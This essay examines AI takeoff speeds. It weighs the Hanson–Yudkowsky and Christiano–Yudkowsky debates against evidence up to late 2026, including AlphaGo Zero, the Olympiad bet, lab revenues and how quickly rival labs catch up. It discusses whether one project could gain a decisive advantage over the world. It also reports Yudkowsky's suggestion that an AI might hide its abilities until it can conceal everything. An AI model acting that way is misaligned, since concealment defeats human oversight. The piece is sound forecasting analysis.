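Hanson used "content" to mean the knowledge and methods that people have accumulated over generations. He said that if a group of people with somewhat better brains started again alone in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them. Yudkowsky thought that a good enough architecture, meaning the basic design of a mind, could make most of this content unnecessary. He thought people outcompete species that have had millions of years longer to learn because those species lack the human architecture.

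In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying any human games and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side of the debate. The program did better without centuries of human Go knowledge, and one laboratory had built it without relying on a market of specialised suppliers. Go programs had also gone from losing to professionals to being far better than any person in about two years. He argued that this showed AI could improve very quickly even without improving itself.

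Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another simple tool that beats people at a narrow task, as computers have long done at sorting lists. In an earlier post, *How Different AGI Software*, he had compared a Go program to a single firm's product and a general AI to a whole nation's economy. One invention can transform a product, but a nation depends on so many inventions that it grows much more steadily. He asked anyone who thought AI software was different to collect data on software projects to show the difference.

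AlphaGo Zero is also weaker evidence against the importance of computing power than it looks. Yudkowsky noted that it used only four of Google's specialised AI chips, but that was for playing, not training. According to DeepMind's paper, it played 4.9 million games against itself during training and spent about 0.4 seconds on each move. At 200 moves a game, one machine playing one game at a time would have needed about twelve years to play them all.

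1a3orn weighed AlphaGo Zero against language models, the most general AI systems. Developers train these models on a large share of everything people have written and work hard to get the mixture of text right. If language models matter more than AlphaGo Zero for future general intelligence, this evidence slightly favours Hanson, and if they don't, it may favour Yudkowsky. 1a3orn was unsure which was true and thought neither man could claim to have been proved right. 1a3orn also wrote that developers had needed human data to train AI for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. This is true of StarCraft II, but OpenAI's Dota 2 program learned by playing against itself, although programmers scripted some of its decisions.

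In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project forecaster, said that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, because a simple design with a lot of computing power had again beaten specialised programs. But those models learned from human text, so they support Yudkowsky's view of architecture and Hanson's view of content.

Training has since moved partway back towards the method behind AlphaGo Zero. Laboratories use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and a model trained this way can find solutions that nobody has written down. Every leading general-purpose model has still started by learning from human text. The evidence so far is against Yudkowsky's view that AI could do without human content, but it doesn't show that AI will always need new content from people.

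### Whether it is too early to judge

One commenter on the review thought only a few points were clear. He thought Yudkowsky was right about general architectures and the early arrival of AI, and Hanson was right about the importance of computing power, heavy investment and large projects that sell their products to the world. He thought it reasonable to postpone judging most of the other questions, since Hanson believed the decisive period was still far off and Yudkowsky expected much to change before an intelligence explosion.

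Waiting to score a prediction makes sense when it is about AIs that run their own affairs, such as whether they would trade knowledge with one another. It makes less sense for Yudkowsky's claim about incompatible designs, because he based it on how people did research in 2008. Those designs have since converged, and anyone who expects them to diverge again has to explain why.

### Garfinkel's criticism and the replies

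Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, used some of the same evidence in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* to argue more broadly that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel's examples of overconfidence included the failed dates for AI and Yudkowsky's guess that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the world would arrive by 2010. Yudkowsky made that guess in an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty.

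Garfinkel also thought that the arguments of 2008 had been too weak for their conclusion. He found four main reasons in the debate for expecting a small team with little computing power to transform the world economy:

- A person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte.
- The brain does not look very complicated beside large pieces of software.
- A small difference in architecture separates people from chimpanzees.
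- Natural selection is a simple process, yet it produced the human mind.

He answered the first by pointing out that a human-level AI might need only a fairly short program and still need enormous computing power. Language models now illustrate this. A programmer can write the basic design in a few hundred lines but needs a data centre to train a leading model.

In the main critical reply, a commenter called a mixed record "the price of entry" for people who break new ground, because those who make no big claims have no big mistakes to find. The commenter thought readers should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still take his ideas more seriously than almost anyone else's. Garfinkel didn't dispute Yudkowsky's originality, but answered that the first person to notice a danger can still overestimate it. Another commenter was amazed that anyone saw deep learning as a victory for Hanson,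 when simple, general systems had replaced whole fields of specialised ones. Garfinkel agreed that Hanson had not done well either, citing Cyc and Hanson's belief in many separate modules.

In later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel admitted that he had not properly defended his claim about how much weight Yudkowsky's views deserved, and that he had used the first examples that came to mind. He also clarified that he thought the early arguments for fast takeoff had too many gaps to justify very high confidence, not that later evidence had ruled it out. He still thought Yudkowsky's record showed a bias towards dramatic predictions. Neither he nor 1a3orn worked out whether a decisive lead could still follow self-improvement without the premises that had failed.

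### Which premises the conditional needs

One test is to suppose that a premise is false and ask whether one project would still pull ahead once self-improvement began. In November 2008, Hanson wrote a useful checklist of what determines how far the best of several competitors gets ahead. Leads grow when competitors have unequal resources, when one win makes the next more likely, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when information leaks and when competitors share standards or buy from one another. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added differences in design, and also "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement.

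The conditional doesn't depend on the premises about Cyc and brain emulation. Even if hand-coded knowledge had worked or emulation had come first, an AI that later began to improve itself could still have outrun its rivals. Yudkowsky's success on these two points therefore adds almost nothing to the case for a decisive lead.

A fast AI also doesn't need large insights, because a thousand improvements of 1% each multiply to a gain of about 21,000 times. But luck matters less when the steps are small. If discoveries come at random, a laboratory that averages one large discovery a year will make none in 37% of years, while a laboratory that averages a hundred small ones will usually make roughly 90 to 110. So if progress comes in small steps, similar laboratories should stay close together until one becomes consistently faster.

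The conditional can also be true if AI has to start from human knowledge, since that knowledge is available to every large project. But it requires the leading AI to keep learning after it has absorbed what people know. In 2017 Yudkowsky described an assumption that would prevent this: even very fast thinkers can learn some facts about the world only slowly. The leading AI would then have to wait for the results of its experiments, and its rivals could catch up in the meantime.

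The importance of computing power weakens the forecast of a decisive lead more. If labour and computing power matter equally, as in Cotra's simple calculation, a hundredfold increase in research labour on the same computers speeds up software progress only tenfold. That might still produce a large lead. But if thinking cannot replace experiments at all, progress will stop speeding up once the computers are fully in use. The likely winner also becomes a company with many chips rather than a small group with a new idea, and such companies tend to have rivals that are nearly as well equipped.

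The conditional depends most on the premise that rivals cannot get the leader's gains. Suppose a forecaster gave incompatible designs an 80% chance of keeping those gains from rivals and secrecy an independent 40% chance. The probability that at least one would work was 88%. Designs have since converged, which leaves only the 40% chance from secrecy. If a decisive lead requires the gains to stay with one project, its probability given self-improvement falls by more than half, even though no AI has yet started to improve itself in this way. The forecaster could answer that the takeoff will be too fast for anyone to copy the gains, but then the forecast depends almost entirely on speed.

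Yudkowsky's argument for speed doesn't rely on any of these side predictions. He wrote that evolution improved brains at a steady or rising pace, and that people then improved technology exponentially while their brains barely changed. If an AI used its output to improve its own intelligence, he expected progress either to die out or to explode. For example, a program that makes other programs run faster might make itself 50% faster once and then never improve again. He thought anything between these extremes would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

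That middle range may be wider than Yudkowsky thought. Suppose intelligence I grows at the rate dI/dt = I^a, starting from 1, with time in years. For every value of a from 0 up to 1, growth continues but never reaches infinity in a finite time. If a is one half, intelligence reaches 36 after ten years. Yudkowsky doubted that equations like this could describe a self-improving AI, and he could reply that growth at a pace people would find moderate is still an unlikely coincidence. Nobody can test that directly until an AI's improvements feed back into its own intelligence on a large scale.

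| Premise | Verdict in late 2026 | Does a decisive lead after the trigger depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded knowledge such as Cyc's is not a promising route to AI | Borne out | No |
| AI will arrive before brain emulation | Very likely to be borne out | No |
| AIs cannot easily share what they have learned | Refuted in practice, although direct exchange is still hard | Yes, unless secrecy or speed keeps rivals from learning it |
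| Incompatible designs keep improvements inside one project | Refuted | Yes, unless secrecy or speed does the same job |
| Algorithms matter far more than computing power | Refuted for progress so far | Partly; without it, computing power may limit the leader's speed |
| A 1996 desktop could run a human-level mind | Open | No, but a takeoff in a basement needs something like it |
| A few large insights will bring AI to human level | Too vague to grade | No, but small steps make early leads smaller |
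| AI can do without human knowledge | Refuted for general-purpose models so far | No, if AI can keep learning beyond what people know |
| Self-improvement will either die out or explode | Untriggered | Yes, unless the leader has some other lasting advantage |

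## Useful AI before takeoff as a test of sudden-jump models

Discontinuity models seem to imply that AI will be worth little until its power jumps. Companies now sell tens of billions of dollars of AI every quarter, and there is still no takeoff that both sides recognise. How much this counts against these models depends on what their supporters expected beforehand. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in September 2021, when the AI industry was much smaller.

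### Christiano's argument

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* set out the gradualist case. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world. He relied partly on investors' self-interest. If a project could raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime.

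Most technologies improve step by step. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a post that largely sides with Christiano, gives the example of guns, which were worse than crossbows at first and gradually got better. Powered flight came suddenly, mainly because few people were working on it, and nuclear weapons did because a chain reaction needs several breakthroughs at once. AI is too valuable for people to neglect, so if its power jumps, it will more likely be because of a threshold like the one in nuclear physics.

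Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. This requires four years of growth averaging 19% before any year of 100%. He forecast that this would happen, and that an eight-year doubling (9% a year) would also come before a two-year one (41%). World output now grows by about 3% a year, so even his slow takeoff would be far faster than any world growth on record. He said that AI would affect the world sooner if takeoff was slow. Yudkowsky objected that gradualists usually expect large effects later in calendar time, and that these effects come early only relative to superintelligence.

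### Yudkowsky's picture

*Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) contains Yudkowsky's line-by-line reply to the essay and the discussion that followed. Yudkowsky expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone within seconds.

Yudkowsky denied that an AI with 95% of the final design would have even 10% of the final system's effect. Nobody had launched a currency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. His main example was the step from chimpanzees to humans. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only humans developed mathematics and built spaceships.

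Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI developers aim directly at usefulness. The blog compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap when it opened one, but few companies that care about profit would make that mistake. Yudkowsky answered that a fairly small change to an ape's brain produced very general abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for, so such changes are possible.

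He also thought regulation would keep useful AI off the market. People can already design a vaccine in a day but must wait far longer for permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour would change little. An AI might also hide its abilities, waiting while it could conceal only 95% of what it was doing and acting once it could conceal everything. He expected the decisive system to be an odd prototype at the edge of a crowded field, as the first atomic pile was within military research. One team might spend $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it.

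Of these reasons, regulation is the one that should most clearly keep sales small. The others are compatible with large sales, because companies could earn a lot from one kind of AI while a different kind approached its threshold.

### What each of them ruled out

In a post from the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky (*Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.*, 2008) explained that he tried to ask whether a possibility was allowed or prohibited, rather than what would happen. This makes sense if the future is hard to predict, but it means many outcomes fit his view, and in 2021 he still ruled out very few.

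| Event before takeoff | Christiano in 2021 | Yudkowsky in 2021 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants improve and earn steadily more | Expected | Allowed, as were stagnation and a sudden leap | Happened, with very fast growth |
| AI is a "pretty big deal" by 2031 without dramatic general AI | Expected | Would be mildly surprised | On course |
| Companies spend and earn trillions of dollars a year from AI | Expected | Close to prohibited | Not yet |
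| World output grows by 10% in a year because of AI | Very likely | Hard, but not forbidden | Not yet |
| Output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Predicted | Ruled out | Open |
| A prototype with little earlier investment in its approach ends the world | Ruled out | Allowed, and likely if AI came soon | Has not happened |

Christiano and Yudkowsky differed most clearly over whether AI would involve trillions of dollars before takeoff. Christiano expected companies eventually to spend trillions a year on AI research and the hardware for it, largely in the hope of future profit, and probably to earn trillions as well. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He had no such objection to smaller sums, and imagined a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions within ten years.

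### Why they struggled to bet

*MIRI Conversations*, a later attempt to summarise these discussions, observes that the participants tended to talk past each other and had trouble finding predictions that would test their views. They had this trouble with Codex. Christiano guessed that it would earn less than $10 million a year at first and then double its income every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He might have bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's exact curve. Christiano wanted a bet on whether income would be above or below some figure, but doubted they would find one, since neither would be surprised if the product failed.

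Money would have been the natural measure of whether an AI mattered, but Yudkowsky expected regulation to block most products. He therefore didn't predict that anyone would suddenly earn a fortune from AI, even though he thought someone might suddenly end the world. Christiano called this his main lesson from the conversation. He added that if Yudkowsky's view made no distinctive predictions about the near future, he shouldn't claim credit when that future arrived. By the same rule, gradualists get no credit for predicting products that Yudkowsky's view also allowed.

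Another problem with long-range bets was that Yudkowsky could win them only as the world ended. In early 2022 Christiano offered to bet at a 25% probability that AI would drive growth above 10% for four consecutive years before 2045. Four years of 10% growth would raise output by about 46%, well short of a doubling. Yudkowsky would have won once the world was too close to ending for four such years to occur, which Christiano admitted was unsatisfying.

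Christiano made one nearer-term forecast, that Nvidia would be unable to keep charging far more for its chips than they cost to make. So far he has been wrong. Xinhua, in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, or 56 cents of profit per dollar of sales. Yudkowsky had declined to make his own forecast, so he gets no credit for Christiano's error.

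### The Olympiad bet

The one bet Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six problems for school students. According to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the question was whether an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal under the usual time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

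Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money, and measured it in bits, where one bit is a factor of two. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. After a gold medal, someone who had trusted the two equally could give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight. Christiano later withdrew this recommendation because neither had thought about the question very carefully.

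In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six IMO problems, just enough for gold. OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, according to the company's statement in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. According to a later comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a prediction market on the question resolved "yes", with Christiano's confirmation. Both models missed the sixth problem, so neither met the condition of Christiano's separate 4% forecast. Yudkowsky won the bet, although he too had thought a gold medal unlikely. His Brier penalty is 0.71, and Christiano's is 0.85.

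Christiano had written in advance that losing the bet might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, a Bayes factor of 2.3. But he also thought the bet would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in proving theorems by machine. The way AI reached gold supports that caution. It reached the silver-medal standard in 2024 and gold a year later, and Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. Gold came sooner than either man had thought likely, but AI reached it in steps, so the bet was a better test of their timing than of sudden jumps.

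### What AI earns before takeoff

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). The Next Web, in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), reported that OpenAI's revenue had almost tripled over the same period. At this rate, the two companies' combined revenue is about $108 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of world output. Both made operating losses in the quarter, which fits Christiano's expectation that investors would pay for AI in the hope of later profits.

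These sales refute the premise that AI would be of little use until its last piece was in place. They also show that regulation has not kept AI off the market, at least for software. But the growth has been much less steady than in Christiano's example. If Codex's income had started at $10 million in 2021 and doubled every year, it would have reached $320 million in 2026. Anthropic, which gets only part of its income from coding, earned more than fifty times that in three months. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as Codex.

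Rapid growth could even make Christiano's own forecast fail. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* imagines an AI that can fully replace human workers and whose output triples every year. One can extend the example to other growth rates. Suppose the rest of the economy produces a constant 1 and AI adds a, which multiplies by g each year. Total output first doubles within a year when

1 + g·a = 2(1 + a), so a = 1/(g − 2).

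Total output at that point is (g − 1)/(g − 2), up from about 1 four years earlier, so it has doubled over those four years only if g is about 3 or less. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue grew about 5.5-fold in a year. If AI's output kept growing at that rate, total output would rise by only 29% in the four years before its first one-year doubling. By Christiano's measure that is a fast takeoff, even though AI's output would have grown smoothly throughout.

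Revenue is a poor proxy for AI's output, and its growth may be slowing. Fortune put Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth at 47%, down from 144% the quarter before. Its article *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had hardly changed in two months. Still, the example shows that useful AI can come before takeoff without the four-year doubling that Christiano predicted.

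### A rough Bayes factor

The probabilities in this calculation are illustrative assumptions. The evidence is that AI companies earn more than $100 billion a year by late 2026, given that takeoff has not happened by then. The absence of takeoff is separate evidence, and conditioning on it keeps it out of the calculation.

Suppose a gradualist in 2021 should have given this evidence a probability of 0.6. Someone with a strict discontinuity model, in which AI is of little use before the jump, might have given it 0.2. A silent discontinuity model implies nothing about earlier products, so its supporters would have forecast sales from the same trends as everyone else and also given 0.6. The last two columns of the table use different prior probabilities of a fast takeoff, Christiano's one in three and a confident proponent's 90%.

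| Discontinuity model | Probability of the evidence | Bayes factor for gradualism | Sudden jump, from 33% | Sudden jump, from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.2 | 3 | 14% | 75% |
| Half strict, half silent | 0.4 | 1.5 | 25% | 86% |
| Silent | 0.6 | 1 | 33% | 90% |

In the middle row, the strict version's share of the discontinuity camp falls from 50% to 25%, so the evidence there mainly moves people from one discontinuity model to another. The factor of 1.5 is also smaller than the factor of 2.3 (in the other direction) that Christiano had assigned to losing the Olympiad bet.

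Yudkowsky's answers in 2021 put him near the end of the table for models that predict little about how useful AI will be before takeoff. If AI companies earned trillions of dollars a year before takeoff, that would be much stronger evidence against his view. If his view implied a probability of 0.1 for that outcome and Christiano's implied 0.6, it would favour gradualism by 6 to 1. Revenue would have to grow at least tenfold first, but investment may reach trillions of dollars a year sooner. Anthropic alone disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments in its filing, spread over several years.

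### The reply, and when Yudkowsky made it

Proponents can accept all of this evidence and still deny that it concerns takeoff. In 2021, Yudkowsky conceded that AI might reach or pass human level without recursive self-improvement, and added that fast gains could come well before an intelligence explosion started. He therefore found it more plausible that the world would spend a while with AI that was general but not superintelligent, though he wasn't sure this would help anyone.

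On this account, the years of useful products are a stage on the way to an explosion, and the danger is greater in one respect, because people could reach a dangerous level of AI without first solving self-improvement.

Critics answer that Yudkowsky said this afterwards. In 2008 he thought it unlikely that programmers could push AI smoothly even to average human ability. He began to revise his view after AI improved quickly without improving itself. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes him saying in 2017, after AlphaGo, that self-improvement was only one input to the general question of how fast AI gains ability. In 2021, after GPT-3, he described scaling without self-improvement as a weird surprise. Christiano's rule for such cases, which he stated when they discussed Nvidia, was that Yudkowsky was welcome to make a competing forecast, but if he didn't, he could not say in retrospect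 that events had proved him right.

The remark came after GPT-3, so it doesn't change how GPT-3 counts against the 2008 model. But it came before ChatGPT and nearly all of today's revenue, so judges can fairly use it as evidence of what Yudkowsky expected from 2022 on. He should lose credit for being surprised by GPT-3 but very little for the later sales, whether or not it is legitimate to revise a theory this way.

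### No jump so far and no jump later

Strong sales before takeoff show that AI can be valuable without a jump, but a jump could still come later. According to Christiano, people who work on AI safety roughly agree that progress would already be very fast by the time AI reached human level, and mainly disagree about what happens before then. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* adds that his view is compatible with an explosion if a superhuman AI suddenly appeared in a world without other advanced AI. So he could be right about the years before takeoff without refuting what Yudkowsky expects afterwards.

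A record of ordinary progress weakens the case for a threshold, but slowly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2. Yudkowsky thinks most steps of that size might bring ordinary improvements and one might bring an AI that conquers the world. Suppose an observer sees a 50% chance that no threshold exists and a 50% chance that one exists, with each step having a 10% chance of crossing it. After three ordinary steps, the probability that a threshold exists falls from 50% to 42%.

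Progress without a jump could also be very fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The post describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. In the model, AI becomes far better than people within another year.

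Christiano also argued that if one AI could reach superintelligence in a day, an AI built years earlier could have done it in a month and would have taken off first. This premise is untriggered, and sales figures cannot test it, because a product can earn billions of dollars without being able to improve itself.

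## What copying between laboratories says about leads after takeoff

Critics of the forecast argue that rivals would keep up with an AI that had begun to improve itself, because laboratories already catch up with one another quickly. This argument is more direct than one from sales figures, which cannot show whether rivals would keep up. It has three premises: techniques now reach rivals within months, the channels that carry them would stay open after self-improvement began, and copying would be fast enough to matter once progress sped up. If all three hold, no project could get far ahead.

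We can already check the claim about today's laboratories against evidence, but the claims about what happens after takeoff are largely untriggered. Someone might be certain of the first claim, give the channels for copying a 0.7 probability of surviving takeoff, and give copying a 0.5 probability of being fast enough if they survive. That person should give the whole argument a probability of 0.35.

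### How closely rivals follow now

The best-documented case is the reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, and hid most of the working from users. Google released its own on 19 December, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, reports that R1 reached several of the same score thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview.

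R1 was an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared such models with the first publicly available proprietary model to reach the same score. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026, while Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from three in its earlier estimate.

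Measured lags are longer on private tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, included tests that DeepSeek could not have seen and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months. The 17-benchmark analysis found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones, probably in part because developers train for the public tests. Some of the difference may be spurious, since evaluators often run open models through outside hosts that can degrade their performance.

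The lag also depends on the skill. In July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* reported that Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, after it beat leading American models at coding the visible parts of websites. The same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found the model significantly weaker than the newest leading models at cyberattacks.

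Estimates of the trend also differ. The 17-benchmark analysis found that the gap had grown since R1. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the lag by the length of task a model can complete and put it at about 4.4 months. It estimated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Mozilla also observes that the gap resets with every release cycle, which is a reason not to extrapolate.

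All these measurements support the premise that rivals catch up within months, though "months" could mean two or ten. They don't establish that the rivals copied anything, because a laboratory working in isolation could also be four months behind.

### How techniques travel

Publication is the easiest channel to document. DeepSeek described how it had trained R1 by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer could check. Four days later, Jiayi Pan, a graduate student at Berkeley, announced that his group had reproduced the effect in a small model on an arithmetic game for about $30 of computing.

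Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. In the summer of 2025 Meta, which had fallen behind, hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored about as well on Epoch AI's general index as Claude Opus 4.6 had two months earlier. Meta also had enormous data centres, which may explain part of this progress.

Laboratories can also distil a rival's model by training their own on its outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA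 and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of such copying. The agencies called it the core of the companies' strategy and said it had significantly shortened their development times.

Finally, rivals can discover the same technique independently. Google had studied how to make models reason for years and didn't need DeepSeek's report or OpenAI's outputs to build a reasoning model. DeepSeek reported that one version of R1 had learned to reason by trial and error, without worked examples. But the American agencies say DeepSeek used copied outputs to train both R1 and V3, the model it was built on. R1 therefore probably resulted from both copying and rediscovery, and nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much each contributed.

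This uncertainty matters for what happens after the trigger, because a leader can restrict access to its outputs but cannot stop others from having the same idea.

### The delay at the new pace

Suppose one laboratory is three months ahead when its AI starts to improve itself, and its progress then becomes ten times faster. By the time its rival reaches the same point at the old pace, three months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken thirty months at that pace. That is roughly the distance from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, to the best models of late 2026. If the rival's pace then also rises tenfold, the gap stays at thirty months of progress at the old pace, but the rival needs only three months to cover it.

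Now suppose the rival can copy whatever the leader does after a delay of one month. Once it has copied the system that caused the jump, it stays one month behind, and in one month the leader makes ten months of old-rate progress. The gap is therefore about ten months. In general,

gap in old-rate progress = leader's pace × copying delay,

where the pace is 1 before the trigger. A one-month delay seems short because at the old pace it costs only a month of progress.

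AI may also speed up copying. If copying becomes ten times faster too, the one-month delay falls to about three days and the gap shrinks to one month of progress at the old rate.

| Situation after the leader's pace rises tenfold | Rival's delay | Gap in old-rate progress |
|---|---|---|
| Rival reaches the trigger by its own work | 3 months | 30 months |
| Rival copies at an unchanged speed | 1 month | 10 months |
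| Rival copies twice as fast | 15 days | 5 months |
| Rival copies ten times as fast | 3 days | 1 month |

One month is an optimistic figure for the rival. The four-month average lag that Epoch AI measured remains even after rivals have used every channel open to them. If that delay stayed the same while progress became ten times as fast, it would equal forty months of progress at the old rate. Perhaps three of the four months are research that AI could do ten times as fast, and the fourth is spent waiting for chip deliveries, contracts and new employees' notice periods. The delay would then fall to 1.3 months, which equals thirteen months of progress at the old rate, about three times today's gap.

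In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give a general reason to expect this kind of partial speed-up. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade, but people and institutions would not speed up with it. They compare the result to a century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. By the same reasoning, AI would speed up the reimplementation of published methods, but not job changes, leaks of documents or negotiations for computing power.

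All of this assumes the leader speeds up first. If it sold its AI researchers to everyone, every laboratory might speed up at once. The original three-month lead would then still equal three months of progress at the old rate, which the rival would cover in about nine days.

### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow takeoff. He started from the gradualists' own picture of a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. He thought a country with a thirty-year technological lead could have conquered the rest during or after the Industrial Revolution. At the faster pace, the necessary lead would shrink to between about four months and three years, and technology companies often have leads of that size. He expected spying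 and leaks to speed up much less than research, so a company that kept its discoveries to itself might hold its lead for long enough.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo withdrew a central step of his argument because he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose every project can find ten ideas a year, and the leader has thirty that nobody else knows. Its rivals are then three years behind. If every project starts finding a hundred ideas a year, those thirty ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months. It would need three hundred to stay three years ahead.

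Kokotajlo illustrated this with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars, which represents public research, the second car will soon be much less than three seconds behind. He concluded that if the leading project produces only a small share of all progress, its lead in time will shrink automatically as progress speeds up.

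The cars and the thirty-month example give different results because they differ in who accelerates. In the thirty-month example, the leader has three months of fast progress to itself, whereas in Kokotajlo's corrected model most of the speed-up reaches everyone. The dispute about copying is therefore partly about whether the trigger would speed up only one laboratory.

One reader replied that the flaw changed only the timing, not the main claim. Kokotajlo disagreed, saying the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion for a takeoff spread across many projects. Another reader asked whether the ability to take over the world might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo thought it might, and that a better model would probably work that way. A third reader suggested that leaks and spying depend on people and so would lag behind research. Kokotajlo agreed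 that this would help the leader but was unsure it would be enough.

He still defended a narrower claim: if a single company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough. We can test this against his own yardstick, a lead equal to thirty years of progress at the old rate. At ten times the old rate, the world makes ten years' worth of progress each year, and the company makes three of those in secret. Even if nobody rediscovers any of its work, it needs ten years to get thirty years ahead. At a hundred times the old rate, it needs one year. His claim is therefore plausible only towards the fast end of his range, unless a smaller lead in AI is worth as much as a much larger lead in technology generally. The laboratory with a three-month lead would be only two and a half years ahead at ten times the old rate, and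 would need 120 times the old rate to be thirty years ahead.

Christiano accepted that a major country could pull ahead of others and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could do the same, because a company that refuses to sell its technology gives up the income it needs to buy computers and other people's inventions. Kokotajlo answered that investors sometimes fund unprofitable laboratories for years. He also thought a company could gain control of a government without fighting it, through lobbying and similar means.

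### Whether the channels would survive

The simplest way for a leader to stop copying is to keep its best model private, so that rivals cannot train on its outputs. The published lags do not cover private models. Raschka notes that laboratories' private models may have reached the scores in his comparison sooner. Anthropic took a step in this direction in November when it decided to hold back its new advanced models, although its stated reason was safety.

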